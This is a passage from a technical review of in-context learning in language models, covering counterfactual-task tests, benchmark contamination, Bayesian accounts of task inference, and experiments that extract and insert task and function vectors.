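Conflict tests can also state the new rule in words. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) altered eleven familiar tasks, keeping the general procedure but changing the right answers. Models had to add in base 8, 9, 11 or 16, run a version of the programming language Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped.

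In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 35 is 62. In base 9 the units still add up to twelve, but twelve is one nine and three units, so the answer is 63. A model that writes 62 when asked to add in base 9 has followed the usual rule. The test needs sums whose answers differ between the two bases, which rules out 21 + 34 because it is 55 in both.

A model might also fail because it didn't understand what "base 9" means. Wu and colleagues checked for this with a simpler question under the same rule, such as which number comes after 28 (30 in base 9). The models they tested, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, did better than chance on most altered tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the ordinary versions. All four date from 2023 or earlier, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current models.

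If the two versions are equally hard, a drop in score proves that part of the ordinary score depends on something that works only under the usual rule. That could be either a store of memorised sums or a real procedure for addition with "carry at ten" built in, so a drop doesn't establish that the model is continuing memorised text. The answers it still gets right are also informative, because reciting the usual answer of 62 would be wrong when the new rule gives 63.

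Models may do worse on the altered versions simply because those versions are harder. Wu and colleagues considered difficulty when choosing the number bases, but a model may have had less practice in one base than another even if the sums take the same number of steps. Most people would be slower and less accurate in base 9, which wouldn't show that they had only memorised sums. The wrong answers can help to distinguish these explanations. If the correct base-9 answer is 63, an answer of 62 suggests that the model used the usual base-10 rule, while 64 looks like a slip in applying the base-9 rule.

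A similar dispute arose over letter puzzles such as "a b c is to a b d as i j k is to what?" Critics of earlier work by Webb, Holyoak and Lu shuffled the alphabet so that the familiar order no longer gave the answer, and cited models' failures as evidence against general reasoning. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied with evidence that models can solve the shuffled versions. These successes are hard to explain by recall of the usual alphabet, and are a reason not to treat one model's failure as a general limit.

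*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that two smaller models were less accurate on problems with premises that contradict known facts. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% in the model with 7 billion parameters, and from 64.2% to 36.0% in the one with 3 billion. The paper concludes that the models consistently recite what they know, and supports this with an example of a model's written reasoning. "Consistently" is too strong, since the larger of the two still solved about two in five of these problems.

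Niu and colleagues designed a task in which the model has to use one stored fact and override another. The prompt's premise is that Canada and Germany have switched capitals. It states that Canada's capital is now Berlin and ends just before the name of Germany's capital. The answer is Ottawa, which isn't in the prompt, so the model can't copy it.

A failure on this task is harder to interpret than a success. A model that writes "Berlin" may have recalled the real fact from training or copied the only capital in the prompt. "Ottawa" rules out both explanations, but a model could still produce it through a shortcut, such as naming the real capital of the other country in the prompt, without representing the imagined switch. Niu and colleagues found that the Pythia models' performance fluctuated more during training on this task than on the study's other tasks. They suggest that this is because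 the task requires both factual knowledge and the ability to set it aside.

### Tests that may be in the training data

Min, Wei and Pan and their colleagues all used public datasets, which may have been in the models' training data. To look for the effect of this, Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, compared results on datasets released before and after each model's training data was collected. They tested 12 models, from GPT-3 to Vicuna, on 16 classification datasets. On the older datasets, models were much more likely to beat a baseline that gives every example the most common label.

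Li and Flanigan then took the newer datasets and left out every case in which they could get a model to generate examples of the task. The model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of the remaining 51 pairs of model and dataset.

Li and Flanigan found no relation between a dataset's age and the accuracy of models trained specifically for it, which suggests that newer datasets aren't simply harder. But the figure of 1 in 51 has other problems. The open models scored close to the baseline even on datasets from before 2021, so contamination isn't needed to explain their failures on newer ones. The filter may also have removed genuine successes, because Li and Flanigan didn't require the generated examples to match real ones, and a capable model can make up a labelled film review for a dataset it has never seen.

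Li and Flanigan also searched the extra training data of Alpaca, a modified LLaMA model. The data contained eight examples of the SST-2 task, and Alpaca scored 14.6 points higher than LLaMA on that task. But it gained 24.2 points on another dataset, CREPE, for which the search found no examples. On Spider, a task of translating questions into database queries, models that reproduced more of the dataset word for word also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.88. Li and Flanigan say they can't determine how much of the improvement came from contamination. Newer and better models might well memorise more and also write better queries.

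The link that Golchin and colleagues found between memorisation and the benefit of demonstrations has the same weakness. Prompts with demonstrations tended to beat prompts without them when models showed memorisation of around 40% or more of the data. But longer prompts both bring out more memorised text and give more information about the task, so memorisation and the benefit of demonstrations could rise together without one causing the other. Accuracy was higher on memorised examples even without demonstrations, which suggests that some of the gap does not come from in-context learning. The texts in the demonstrations did more than their labels to bring out memorised data, but a model that remembers a review may not remember its label.

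Contamination also differs from continuing memorised text, because a model that saw labelled film reviews in training may be retrieving a general skill. These correlations are good reasons to distrust a high benchmark score as evidence of task learning, but researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with and without the memorised examples to find out whether those examples caused the score.

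### What each test rules out

| Test | Informative result | Ruled out | Still possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random labels | Accuracy barely falls | The model needs correct pairs | It uses the pairs when they are consistent |
| Flipped labels | Accuracy far below 50% | Memorised continuation; recognition that ignores the pairs | A stored rule of opposites |
| Meaningless labels | Accuracy well above chance | Reliance on what the labels mean | New names for familiar classes |
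| Altered rules | Correct answers that differ from the usual ones | Reciting the usual answer | Retrieval of a less common rule |
| Swapped capitals | "Ottawa" | Copying from the prompt; recalling Germany's real capital | A shortcut through the other country |
| Datasets newer than the training data | Accuracy above the baseline | Recall of those examples, unless they leaked early | Retrieval of a familiar kind of task |

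## How a network can work out which task it is facing

Researchers can't be certain that a task is new to a large language model, but they can be with small transformers they train themselves. They invent the tasks, train a network on some of them and test it on others. If the tasks are simple enough, they can also calculate the best possible prediction at every step and compare it with the network's.

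### Averaging over possible tasks

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the idea that every document has a hidden "concept" that shapes all of it. Wikipedia biographies, for instance, tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that learns to infer the concept of a document can do the same with a prompt, because the demonstrations share a concept too. Its prediction is an average over concepts:

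p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The left-hand side is the probability of an output given the prompt. On the right, p(output | concept, prompt) is the probability that the output would have if that concept were the correct one. The last term, p(concept | prompt), is the posterior, meaning the probability of the concept after counting the evidence in the prompt. The symbol Σ means adding up over all concepts. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

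p(concept | prompt) = p(prompt | concept) × p(concept) / p(prompt)

Here p(concept) is the prior, which reflects how common the concept was in training, and p(prompt | concept) is how probable the concept makes the prompt. Dividing by p(prompt) makes the posteriors add up to one.

Suppose a network has trained on rolls of two dice, each equally often. One die is fair. The other shows six half the time and each other face a tenth of the time. The network now sees the rolls 6, 6, 2, 6:

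```
fair die:          1/6 × 1/6 × 1/6  × 1/6 ≈ 0.0008
loaded die:        1/2 × 1/2 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 0.0125
posterior, loaded: 0.0125 / (0.0125 + 0.0008) ≈ 0.94
next roll is six:  0.94 × 1/2 + 0.06 × 1/6 ≈ 0.48
```

A network can replace these multiplications with addition. Each six triples the odds that the die is the loaded one, and any other face multiplies them by 0.6. In natural logarithms, a six adds 1.10 to the log odds and any other face subtracts 0.51. The posterior therefore depends only on the number of sixes and the number of other rolls, which attention can collect from the context.

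### A die that was not in the training data

Now give the network rolls of a new die that always shows six. If the network only averages over the two dice it trained on, it can't give six a probability above 0.5, because neither die does. Another network might ignore the known dice and count:

p(next roll is a) = (n_a + 1) / (t + 6)

Here t is the number of rolls so far, and n_a is how many of them showed face a. Adding one for each of the six faces keeps the probability of an unseen face above zero. The two methods give these probabilities for another six:

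| Sixes in a row so far | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging over two known dice | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Counting | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.95 |

Averaging does better at first, because a few sixes are enough to settle on the loaded die. Counting overtakes it after four sixes, when it gives another six a probability of 0.500 against 0.496 for averaging, and its estimate approaches 1 as more sixes appear. Averaging would do even worse with a die that always shows four. The network would settle on the fair die, because fours are more common on it than on the loaded one, and would keep giving four a probability of about one in six however many fours came up.

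Task retrieval shows up in a network's behaviour as this kind of ceiling, and task learning as predictions that go past it. Only the die is new in this test, because estimating a die's probabilities from its rolls is the same kind of problem the network met when it trained on dice.

Counting and averaging over two dice are both Bayesian, but the two networks have different priors. Averaging over concepts gives exactly the counting formula if the concepts include every possible die and all of them are equally likely at the start.

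Xie and colleagues' theory covers only retrieval, because it assumes that the prompt's concept appears in the training data. They proved that a model given enough demonstrations will find the right concept, provided that each demonstration carries enough evidence to outweigh the unnatural transitions between demonstrations, such as a jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". They also trained small networks on artificial text with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations when prompts used those concepts, but in-context learning failed when prompts used new ones.

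The prior also affects how much evidence a model needs. Chiang and Yogatama (2026), in *Pelican Soup Framework*, treat the hidden concept as an association between labels and meanings, such as "foo" standing for "I like the movie". For an idealised language model that never contradicts itself, they derive a bound on the average over T demonstrations:

average of log p(correct label) ≥ (1/T) × log p(correct association)

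If the correct association has a prior of one in a thousand, the model's total loss on the labels is at most log 1000, or about 6.9, however long the prompt is. This is about the same as the total loss from guessing ten coin flips. Chiang and Yogatama note that uncommon associations, such as "positive" for a bad film, make in-context learning harder, which fits the results with flipped labels. If the correct association has a prior of zero, the bound is infinite, so it places no limit on the loss.

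### Looking for the posterior inside a network

These formulas describe predictions, and a network could arrive at the same predictions in different ways. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for the posterior in the hidden states of small transformers. The networks have 6 or 16 layers and hidden states of 128 numbers, and the dice network trains in about ten minutes on one graphics card. Yan and colleagues used three kinds of data:

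- Dice: each sequence is a series of rolls of one six-sided die, and the task is the die's set of probabilities.
- Linear regression: each sequence is a list of inputs x, each followed by its output y. To get y, multiply the six numbers in x by six hidden weights, add up the results and add some noise. The task is the set of weights.
- Markov chains: the next token depends only on the current one, through a table of probabilities. The task is the table.

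To begin with, each network trained on just three tasks of one kind, for example three dice. The researchers took hidden states from late in the sequences, when the evidence had made the task clear. They averaged these states for each task and subtracted the overall average, which gave one task vector per task. A task vector is a hidden state, or a direction among hidden states, that carries a task. They then tested whether hidden states at any point in a sequence have this form:

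hidden state ≈ average for that position + (β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃) + vector for the current token

The θs are the three task vectors, and the βs are non-negative weights that add up to one. We can picture the task vectors as the corners of a triangle. The hidden state should start near the middle, when the network has little evidence, and move towards one corner as evidence builds up.

The formula fitted well in most layers. By the end of a sequence, the task and the current token explained at least 97.5% of the variation in hidden states in the dice network, and at least 91.6% in all three networks. The fit was worse in the last layers of the regression and Markov networks. In the last two layers of the Markov network, it explained only about 60% and 52% of the variation, because the hidden state there mostly reflects the upcoming prediction.

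Since the researchers had made the tasks, they could calculate the true posterior after every token and compare it with the βs. The two stayed close in all three networks. In a middle layer of the Markov network, the βs accounted for 98% of the variation in the true posterior. The figure was 16% when random vectors of the same length replaced the task vectors.

The researchers found the triangle after sorting the hidden states by task, so the sorting itself could have produced it. To check, they accounted for the current token and then grouped the hidden states into three clusters without using the task labels. Each cluster contained sequences from only one task, and the clusters gave essentially the same task vectors.

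To find out whether the network uses these weights, Yan and colleagues replaced them with random ones and let the network finish its prediction. If the network averages over tasks, its output should match the average that the new weights call for. They measured the mismatch as a divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. It fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. In the regression network, the typical error fell from 2.8 to 1.1. Variations on the Markov experiment show that the choice of vectors matters:

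| Change to the Markov network | Divergence from the intended prediction |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.23 |
| Intended mixture of the three task vectors | 0.06 |
| Only the task with the largest weight | 0.09 |
| Mixture with two task vectors swapped | 0.14 |
| Mixture with all three in the wrong places | 0.20 |
| Mixture of random vectors | 0.22 |

Using only the most heavily weighted task gives a worse match than using the mixture, so the network seems to average over tasks rather than pick the most likely one. The βs meet the conditions for a task estimate. The match isn't perfect, so the network may also use information about the task beyond these weights.

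### Why more training tasks favour task learning

A network trained on three dice can do well by storing all three. Storing thousands takes far more capacity, and counting rolls works for any die.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured when this change happens in linear regression. They compared their networks with two ideal methods. The retrieval method averages the weights of the training tasks, favouring tasks that fit the examples in the prompt. The learning method, ridge regression, calculates new weights from the examples. With a single weight w, so that y is roughly w times x, the two estimates are:

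retrieval: w = Σ wᵢ × exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²) / Σ exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

ridge regression: w = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²)

In the retrieval formula, wᵢ is the weight of training task i, Eᵢ is the sum of that task's squared errors on the examples, and σ² is the amount of noise. Suppose the training tasks have weights of 1 and −1, σ² is 0.25, and the prompt gives y = 2 for x = 1 and y = 4 for x = 2. Retrieval gives 1, the nearer of the two training weights. Ridge regression gives 10 / 5.25, or about 1.9, close to the correct weight of 2.

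Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks matched the retrieval method and did badly on new tasks. With more training tasks, they behaved more like ridge regression. Seeing more examples of each task made a network more like the retrieval method below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and more like ridge regression above it. A network trained on 32,768 tasks did as well as ridge regression even on new tasks halfway between two training tasks.

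Raventós and colleagues found that the network outperformed a version of the retrieval method that blurs the memorised tasks, even though they chose the amount of blurring that worked best on new tasks. This counts against the explanation that the network still retrieves memorised tasks but stores them imprecisely enough to cover some new ones.

It is odd that training produces this result, because retrieval gives better predictions on the training tasks, and those predictions are all that training rewards. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. They call the two methods the memorizing predictor and the generalizing predictor, and they treat a network's output as a weighted average of both. The weights depend on the odds in favour of memorising:

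log odds = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK

N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better the memorizing predictor does on the training sequences, and ΔK is the penalty for its greater complexity. The constants γ and α control how fast evidence builds up during training, and a third constant inside ΔK controls how much complexity counts. To estimate complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and data that each predictor needs. A memorizing predictor for a thousand dice needs a list of them all, while a counting rule takes up the same space however many dice there are.

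Early in training N is small, so the network favours the simpler method. As training continues, the memorizing predictor's better fit counts for more, and a network that had learned to handle new tasks can lose that ability. Training on more tasks delays this loss, and the delay grows faster than the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, classification and drawing coloured balls from urns, which is the dice problem in another form. After fitting the three constants, they could predict the networks' outputs almost perfectly, including under training conditions left out of the fit.

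In the urn experiments, networks drifted slowly towards memorising even when trained on very many tasks, whereas Raventós and colleagues found that long training on very many tasks brought networks closer to ridge regression. The two results may be compatible, because the tasks were different and the drift could be too slow to notice in regression.

Yan and colleagues separated the effect of the number of tasks from the effect of the amount of data for each. Three common tasks supplied 90% of the training sequences, and up to 1,024 rare tasks shared the other 10%, so adding rare tasks left less data for each one. The Markov network switched from retrieval to learning at about 150 rare tasks. Networks with longer hidden states all switched too, but later. When the researchers instead kept each rare task's share of the data constant, the Markov network stayed with retrieval at every number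 of rare tasks they could test this way, up to 256.

How often a network sees each task therefore seems to matter more than how many tasks there are. But the preference for retrieval weakened at 256 tasks, even with the same amount of data per task. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula predicts this, because in it the training needed for memorisation grows faster than the number of tasks. A single data point is only weak evidence for the formula, though.

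### Retrieval and learning in the same network

A network trained on this mixture can retrieve the three common tasks and learn new ones from context. Yan and colleagues investigated whether it uses the same part of the hidden state for both.

There is a geometric reason to expect that it doesn't. The three task vectors lie in a plane, so two numbers specify a position among them. An arbitrary die takes five numbers to describe, because the probabilities of five faces determine the sixth. Yan and colleagues proved that if new tasks vary in many more ways than the task vectors do, and predictions change smoothly with the hidden state, a network that handles new tasks well must use hidden states some distance from that plane. Five isn't many more than two, so the experiment is better evidence here than the theorem.

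In the experiment, they suppressed one part of the hidden state at a time. One intervention targeted the plane of the task vectors. The other targeted a small set of directions at right angles to the plane, which the researchers had found by optimisation on data from rare tasks. The table shows how much of the benefit of context each intervention removed, in per cent, averaged over middle layers:

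| Network | Plane suppressed: common tasks | Plane suppressed: new tasks | Other directions suppressed: common tasks | Other directions suppressed: new tasks | Random directions suppressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dice | 211.1 | 12.1 | 4.0 | 95.8 | 2.9 |
| Markov chains | 132.0 | 13.1 | 2.1 | 99.6 | 3.0 |
| Linear regression | 83.6 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 85.4 | 1.9 |

At 100%, the context no longer helps at all. Above 100%, the intervention does further damage.

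Each intervention severely impairs one ability and largely spares the other, a pattern that neuropsychologists call a double dissociation. Some of the damage to new tasks is unsurprising, because the researchers had searched for directions that matter to rare tasks. They also subtracted more than the whole component along these directions, which reverses it instead of just deleting it. The loss of only 2 to 4% on common tasks under the same treatment is more informative. The separation disappears in the last layers, where the hidden state has to encode the next prediction whatever the task.

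The directions for new tasks overlapped with the task-vector plane early in training and moved away from it as the network became able to learn new tasks. A near-right angle alone would be weak evidence that the two are separate, because two small sets of random directions in 128 dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway. The directions for new tasks carry running statistics of the context, such as how often each token has followed another, which a counting method needs. The result resembles the finding that language models have separate attention heads for recognising tasks and for learning them.

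### When the network keeps the whole history

Dice, regression and Markov chains all allow a network to compress a long context into a few numbers. Yan and colleagues also tried a task where this failed. They took a balanced string of 20 brackets and scattered it among random digits. With a shorter string, (())(), a sequence might look like this:

```
4 ( 0 2 ( 5 ) 1 1 ) 3 ( 2 )
```

The task is the hidden string, one of 16,796 possible strings of 20 brackets. The network learned to predict the sequences almost as well as possible, but its hidden states did not become the sum of a task vector and a recent-token vector. At points where a bracket had to match one much earlier, the hidden string and the last three brackets together explained almost none of the variation in the hidden states.

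The number of brackets still open is enough to determine whether a closing bracket is allowed, but the network had kept the whole history of brackets. The complete list of brackets so far left only about 3% of the variation in hidden states unexplained, while the number still open left 58 to 84% unexplained.

Long-range dependence alone doesn't cause the failure. When Yan and colleagues used Markov chains in which the next token depends on up to ten earlier ones, task vectors still worked, provided the analysis took the same number of recent tokens into account. In the bracket strings, the next token can depend on tokens any distance back. A network can therefore make good use of its context without any compact task estimate. If researchers find no task vector in a language model, the model may still be tracking the task in another form.

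### Bayesian behaviour without Bayesian computation

A network can make Bayesian predictions without representing the probability of each task. The counting rule gives the same predictions as averaging over every possible die, but the network only has to keep a tally. Evidence from Yan and colleagues suggests that networks do something similar for new tasks. The tally still counts as an estimate of the task, since it reflects the die, changes with each roll and affects the prediction. The evidence that a network represents a posterior internally is stronger for familiar tasks, where changing the weights changed the average that the network produced.

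Larger models may not behave in a Bayesian way. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested them on data whose order carries no information, like rolls of a die. A Bayesian predictor for such data must have the martingale property, which means that adding data generated from its own predictions doesn't change those predictions on average. In the two-dice example, the probability of a six after 6, 6, 2, 6 is 0.481. If the network generates another roll itself, the probability becomes 0.493 after a six and 0.469 after anything else. The average of these, weighted by the probability of each roll, is still 0.481, because a generated roll isn't evidence.

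Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all violated this property in some settings. In one example, predictions stayed stable over short imagined continuations but drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data as a Bayesian predictor's would. If a company used such a model to fill in missing drug trial results, the answer could depend on the order in which it filled in the patients' results. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

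Their result rules out exact Bayesian inference by a model that treats the data as independent draws. But language models learn from text, where order almost always matters, and a run of sixes might be the start of a pattern. A model whose prior includes such patterns could fail the test and still update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. However, almost any set of predictions is Bayesian under some prior, so this defence risks being empty. Wurgaft and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the assumptions, but their own account avoids this problem because they specify the priors in advance and then predict how networks behave in new conditions.

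### From small networks to language models

The experiments on small networks show that next-token prediction can produce both task retrieval and task learning, even within one transformer. They can't establish how much a large language model relies on each. Raventós and colleagues note that it isn't clear how to sort a body of text into tasks or measure how varied those tasks are, so nobody can say whether web text falls above or below their threshold. If the amount of data per task matters as much in language as it did in Yan and colleagues' experiments, a model might retrieve common tasks such as translation and rely more on its context for rare ones. That would fit what GPT-3's developers expected, which was that the answer varies by task.

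The theories also make assumptions that language doesn't satisfy. Xie and colleagues generate documents with hidden Markov models, in which each token depends on an unseen state that changes from step to step, and Chiang and Yogatama say this may oversimplify natural language. Wurgaft and colleagues studied problems where only two methods compete. Yan and colleagues proved that a transformer can turn task-vector weights into Bayesian predictions with two extra layers, but their construction needs hidden states with at least as many numbers as there are tasks and tokens combined. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and hidden states of about 4,000 numbers, so it would have to compute these predictions differently.

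Some evidence suggests that large models behave similarly. Yan and colleagues found similar patterns in the hidden states of pretrained language models, both on simple word tasks and in prompts that imply a persona. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also applies a Bayesian account to personas. With the dice, Yan and colleagues changed the hidden states to see whether the output changed too, but they haven't yet done this in the larger models.

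## Extracting a task from one prompt and inserting it in another

Other researchers have changed the hidden states of large language models. In the basic experiment, they take a hidden state from a prompt with demonstrations, put it into a prompt without any, and check whether the model now performs the task. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) describe this test in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*:

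1. Give the model some demonstrations and a throwaway input, such as "apple → red, lime → green, plum →".
2. Record the hidden state at the last arrow, at a layer near the middle of the network. This is the task vector.
3. Start a new prompt that contains only a different input, such as "corn →".
4. At the same layer, overwrite the hidden state at the arrow with the task vector, and let the remaining layers run as usual.
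5. Check whether the model answers "yellow".

The task vector comes from a prompt about plums, so it can't contain the answer for corn. The later layers also can't attend to demonstrations, because the new prompt has none. Hendel and colleagues tried different layers on a separate set of inputs and kept the one that worked best.

They tested seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters on 18 tasks with one-token answers. On average, the task vector preserved 80 to 90% of the accuracy that the models had with demonstrations. Without either, the models got only 10 to 20% of the answers right. These are some of the results for LLaMA-13B, as percentages:

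| Task | Neither | Task vector | Demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next letter of the alphabet | 31 | 100 | 94 |
| Previous letter | 5 | 34 | 50 |
| First item in a list | 77 | 100 | 100 |
| Last item in a list | 7 | 70 | 92 |
| Present tense to past tense | 1 | 100 | 98 |
| Country to capital | 17 | 84 | 86 |
| French to English | 25 | 54 | 72 |

All 18 tasks are familiar, and for many of them the answers have to come from training. For example, a model can't work out the capital of Peru from demonstrations about France and Japan. The task vector only has to indicate which stored ability to use, so these results are evidence for task retrieval but not much evidence about task learning.

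The vectors meet several of the conditions for a task estimate. They work on new inputs, and vectors from different demonstrations of the same task are similar to each other. Hendel and colleagues also inserted a vector for one task into a prompt that demonstrated another. When the prompt demonstrated picking the last item of a list and the vector came from demonstrations of picking the first, LLaMA-7B picked the first item 78% of the time, even though its later layers could still attend to the prompt's demonstrations. The test somewhat favours the vector, because overwriting the hidden state erases everything the demonstrations had contributed to it by that layer.

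### Building a vector from attention heads

A hidden state contains much more than the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, tried to isolate the part that matters by finding the attention heads that carry the task to the last token. They ran each model on many prompts for a task and recorded each head's average output at the last token. Then they shuffled the answers in the demonstrations, so that "hot" might go with "down" and "up" with "cold", and replaced the output of one head at a time with its recorded average:

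effect of a head = p(correct answer, with the head's output replaced) − p(correct answer, without the replacement)

A head with a large effect can restore information about the task that the shuffled demonstrations lack. Todd and colleagues averaged each head's effect over many tasks and kept the heads with the largest averages, 10 out of 448 in GPT-J and 100 out of 5,120 in the largest Llama 2 model. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on correct prompts for that task. The researchers added this vector to the hidden state at the last token of a new prompt instead of replacing that state.

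Adding function vectors about a third of the way through the network raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These figures cover only inputs the model got right with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. Results were similar when the researchers included the other inputs. Adding the average of the whole hidden state raised GPT-J's accuracy only to 9.5%, so choosing the heads made a large difference.

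The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. When given "When I think of the word [test word], it usually means", GPT-J almost never continued with the test word's opposite. With the antonym vector inserted, it did so 68% of the time. The vectors have much less effect when inserted in late layers, which suggests that they don't contain the answers and that later layers still have to compute them. Todd and colleagues compare a function vector to a reference to a function in a computer program.

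This comparison fits task retrieval well, and so does an odd side effect of the English-to-French vector. The vector came from demonstrations of single words, but the model sometimes went on to translate the whole sentence. A stored ability to write French would explain this, since a mapping learned from word pairs alone wouldn't extend to sentences. Researchers also dispute whether such vectors encode the task itself or mainly the form of the answer.

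Todd and colleagues came closer to a new task by doing arithmetic with vectors. They wanted the model to take a list of countries and name the capital of the last one, so they calculated:

capital of last = copy last + capital of first − copy first

With this vector, GPT-J got 60% of the answers right, compared with 32% when it saw ten demonstrations of the combined task. The same method worked badly for translating the last word (6%) or giving its opposite (7%). The successes suggest that choosing a word and transforming it can be separate parts of a vector. But the researchers chose and combined the parts, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would assemble a new task by itself.

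### More demonstrations make better vectors

A model's estimate of the task should improve as it sees more demonstrations. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), Li, Campbell and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by extracting task vectors from prompts with 0 to 32 demonstrations. They used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion. The 14 simple tasks included giving antonyms, naming capitals, choosing a word from a list and counting the colour words among three words.

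On 12 of the tasks, vectors from longer prompts worked better in the Gemma models. Accuracy with these vectors rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy when given the demonstrations directly. A state that tracks the evidence should show this pattern whether the model retrieves the task or learns it.

The two exceptions were counting colours and counting fruits. The models got much better at both with more demonstrations, but vectors from 32-shot prompts recovered less than half of that accuracy in all three Gemma models. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which a single hidden state might not be able to trigger. To count colours, a model may need to process the listed words differently before it reaches the last token, in which case a vector inserted at that token would come too late.

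Vectors can fail to transfer familiar tasks too, so a failed transfer isn't a sign that the model learned something new. In the Qwen3 results, vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy on English-to-French translation, which is as clearly familiar as any task in the study, and on choosing the first of five words.

### The vector appears just before the answer

Li and colleagues wrote "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each answer, and normally took the vector from the colon just before the answer. They also tried the other formatting tokens, including both letters, the colon after "Q" and the line break. At each of these, they trained a probe to identify which of the 14 tasks the prompt showed, and tested whether the hidden state could transfer the task to a prompt without demonstrations.

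The probes identified the task almost perfectly at all of these tokens once the model had seen a full demonstration. They also stayed accurate on nine list tasks with a shared vocabulary, so they didn't depend on each task using different words. But transfer mostly worked only from the colon before the answer. Hidden states from the other tokens usually restored almost none of the model's accuracy.

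Li and colleagues therefore distinguish an inert signal, which persists throughout the prompt, from an active representation that the model forms when it needs to answer. Their follow-up tests weaken this distinction. In the main comparison, they inserted each hidden state at the same kind of token it came from, so a state from a "Q" went into another "Q", well before the answer. When they instead moved hidden states from the colon after "Q" to the colon before the answer, they partly restored some tasks. Some of the information that looked inert may therefore have been in the wrong place to have an effect.

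Longer answers show the same timing. In one test, the model had to give the antonym of one word and then name the company that makes a product. The vector from the colon restored only the antonym. To restore the company name, the researchers had to take a hidden state from the comma between the two answers in a prompt with demonstrations and insert it at the comma in the new answer. Across several such tasks, this gave 20 to 46% accuracy on the next part, depending on the model, compared with less than 1% when they inserted the colon's state at the comma. All the parts were familiar tasks, so the model seems to retrieve each stored ability shortly before using it.

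### How single demonstrations add up

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, took function vectors apart to see what each demonstration contributes. They worked mainly with Gemma 2's 2-billion-parameter model and prompts of three, five or ten demonstrations. To get the vector for one demonstration, they blocked the last token's attention to all the others. They then looked for weights that would rebuild the full vector:

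full vector ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is the vector for demonstration i, and wᵢ is its weight. The weights depend on a demonstration's position and are the same for every prompt in a batch. This sum explained at least 87.5% of the variation in the full vectors, on average. When inserted into prompts without demonstrations, the rebuilt vectors had most of the effect of the originals.

If the task is to capitalise the first letter of a word, the demonstration "river → River" shows the rule clearly, but "Rome → Rome" also fits plain copying. Wang and colleagues wrote prompts with two ambiguous demonstrations for every clear one and found that the heads behind the function vector attended more to the clear ones. An attention head sets its attention weights by comparing a query, calculated at the current token, with a key for each token it can attend to. When they replaced the keys of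 ambiguous demonstrations with keys from clear ones, the heads no longer attended more to the clear demonstrations.

The preference was stronger when the demonstrations could attend to earlier ones. To find out how this helps, Wang and colleagues separately restored its effects on the attention weights and on the information the heads collect. Restoring the effect on the attention weights improved the vectors more consistently.

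This resembles the two-dice calculation, in which an uninformative roll would add nothing. But a Bayesian total keeps growing as evidence comes in, while attention weights always sum to one. A function vector may therefore be closer to a weighted average of the demonstrations, which would make it a better guide to which task they suggest than to how certain the model should be. The additive pattern is also compatible with retrieval, since each demonstration could point towards the same stored task.

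### Tasks that don't fit in one vector

If a task vector is a blend of demonstrations, it might work like one very good demonstration. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose this and derive a limit from it. They start with a simplified transformer whose attention is linear. When such a network sees one demonstration, with input a and output b, its prediction for a new input x is proportional to:

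(a · x) b

The number a · x measures how similar the new input is to the demonstrated one. The output is always a multiple of b. Mathematicians call a mapping like this rank-one.

Suppose the network has to turn x into y and also y into x. Both must be multiples of b, so y = cx for some number c. The mapping is linear, so it also multiplies y by c, which gives x = cy = c²x and means c is either 1 or −1. A rank-one mapping can therefore copy a vector or reverse its sign, but it can't swap two vectors in general.

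Real language models aren't linear, so Dong and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama-7B with two-way tasks. In one, the model had to change the case of a letter, whichever case it started in: "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". The table gives accuracy with ten demonstrations, in per cent:

| Task | Demonstrations | Task vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower case to upper case | 100 | 91 |
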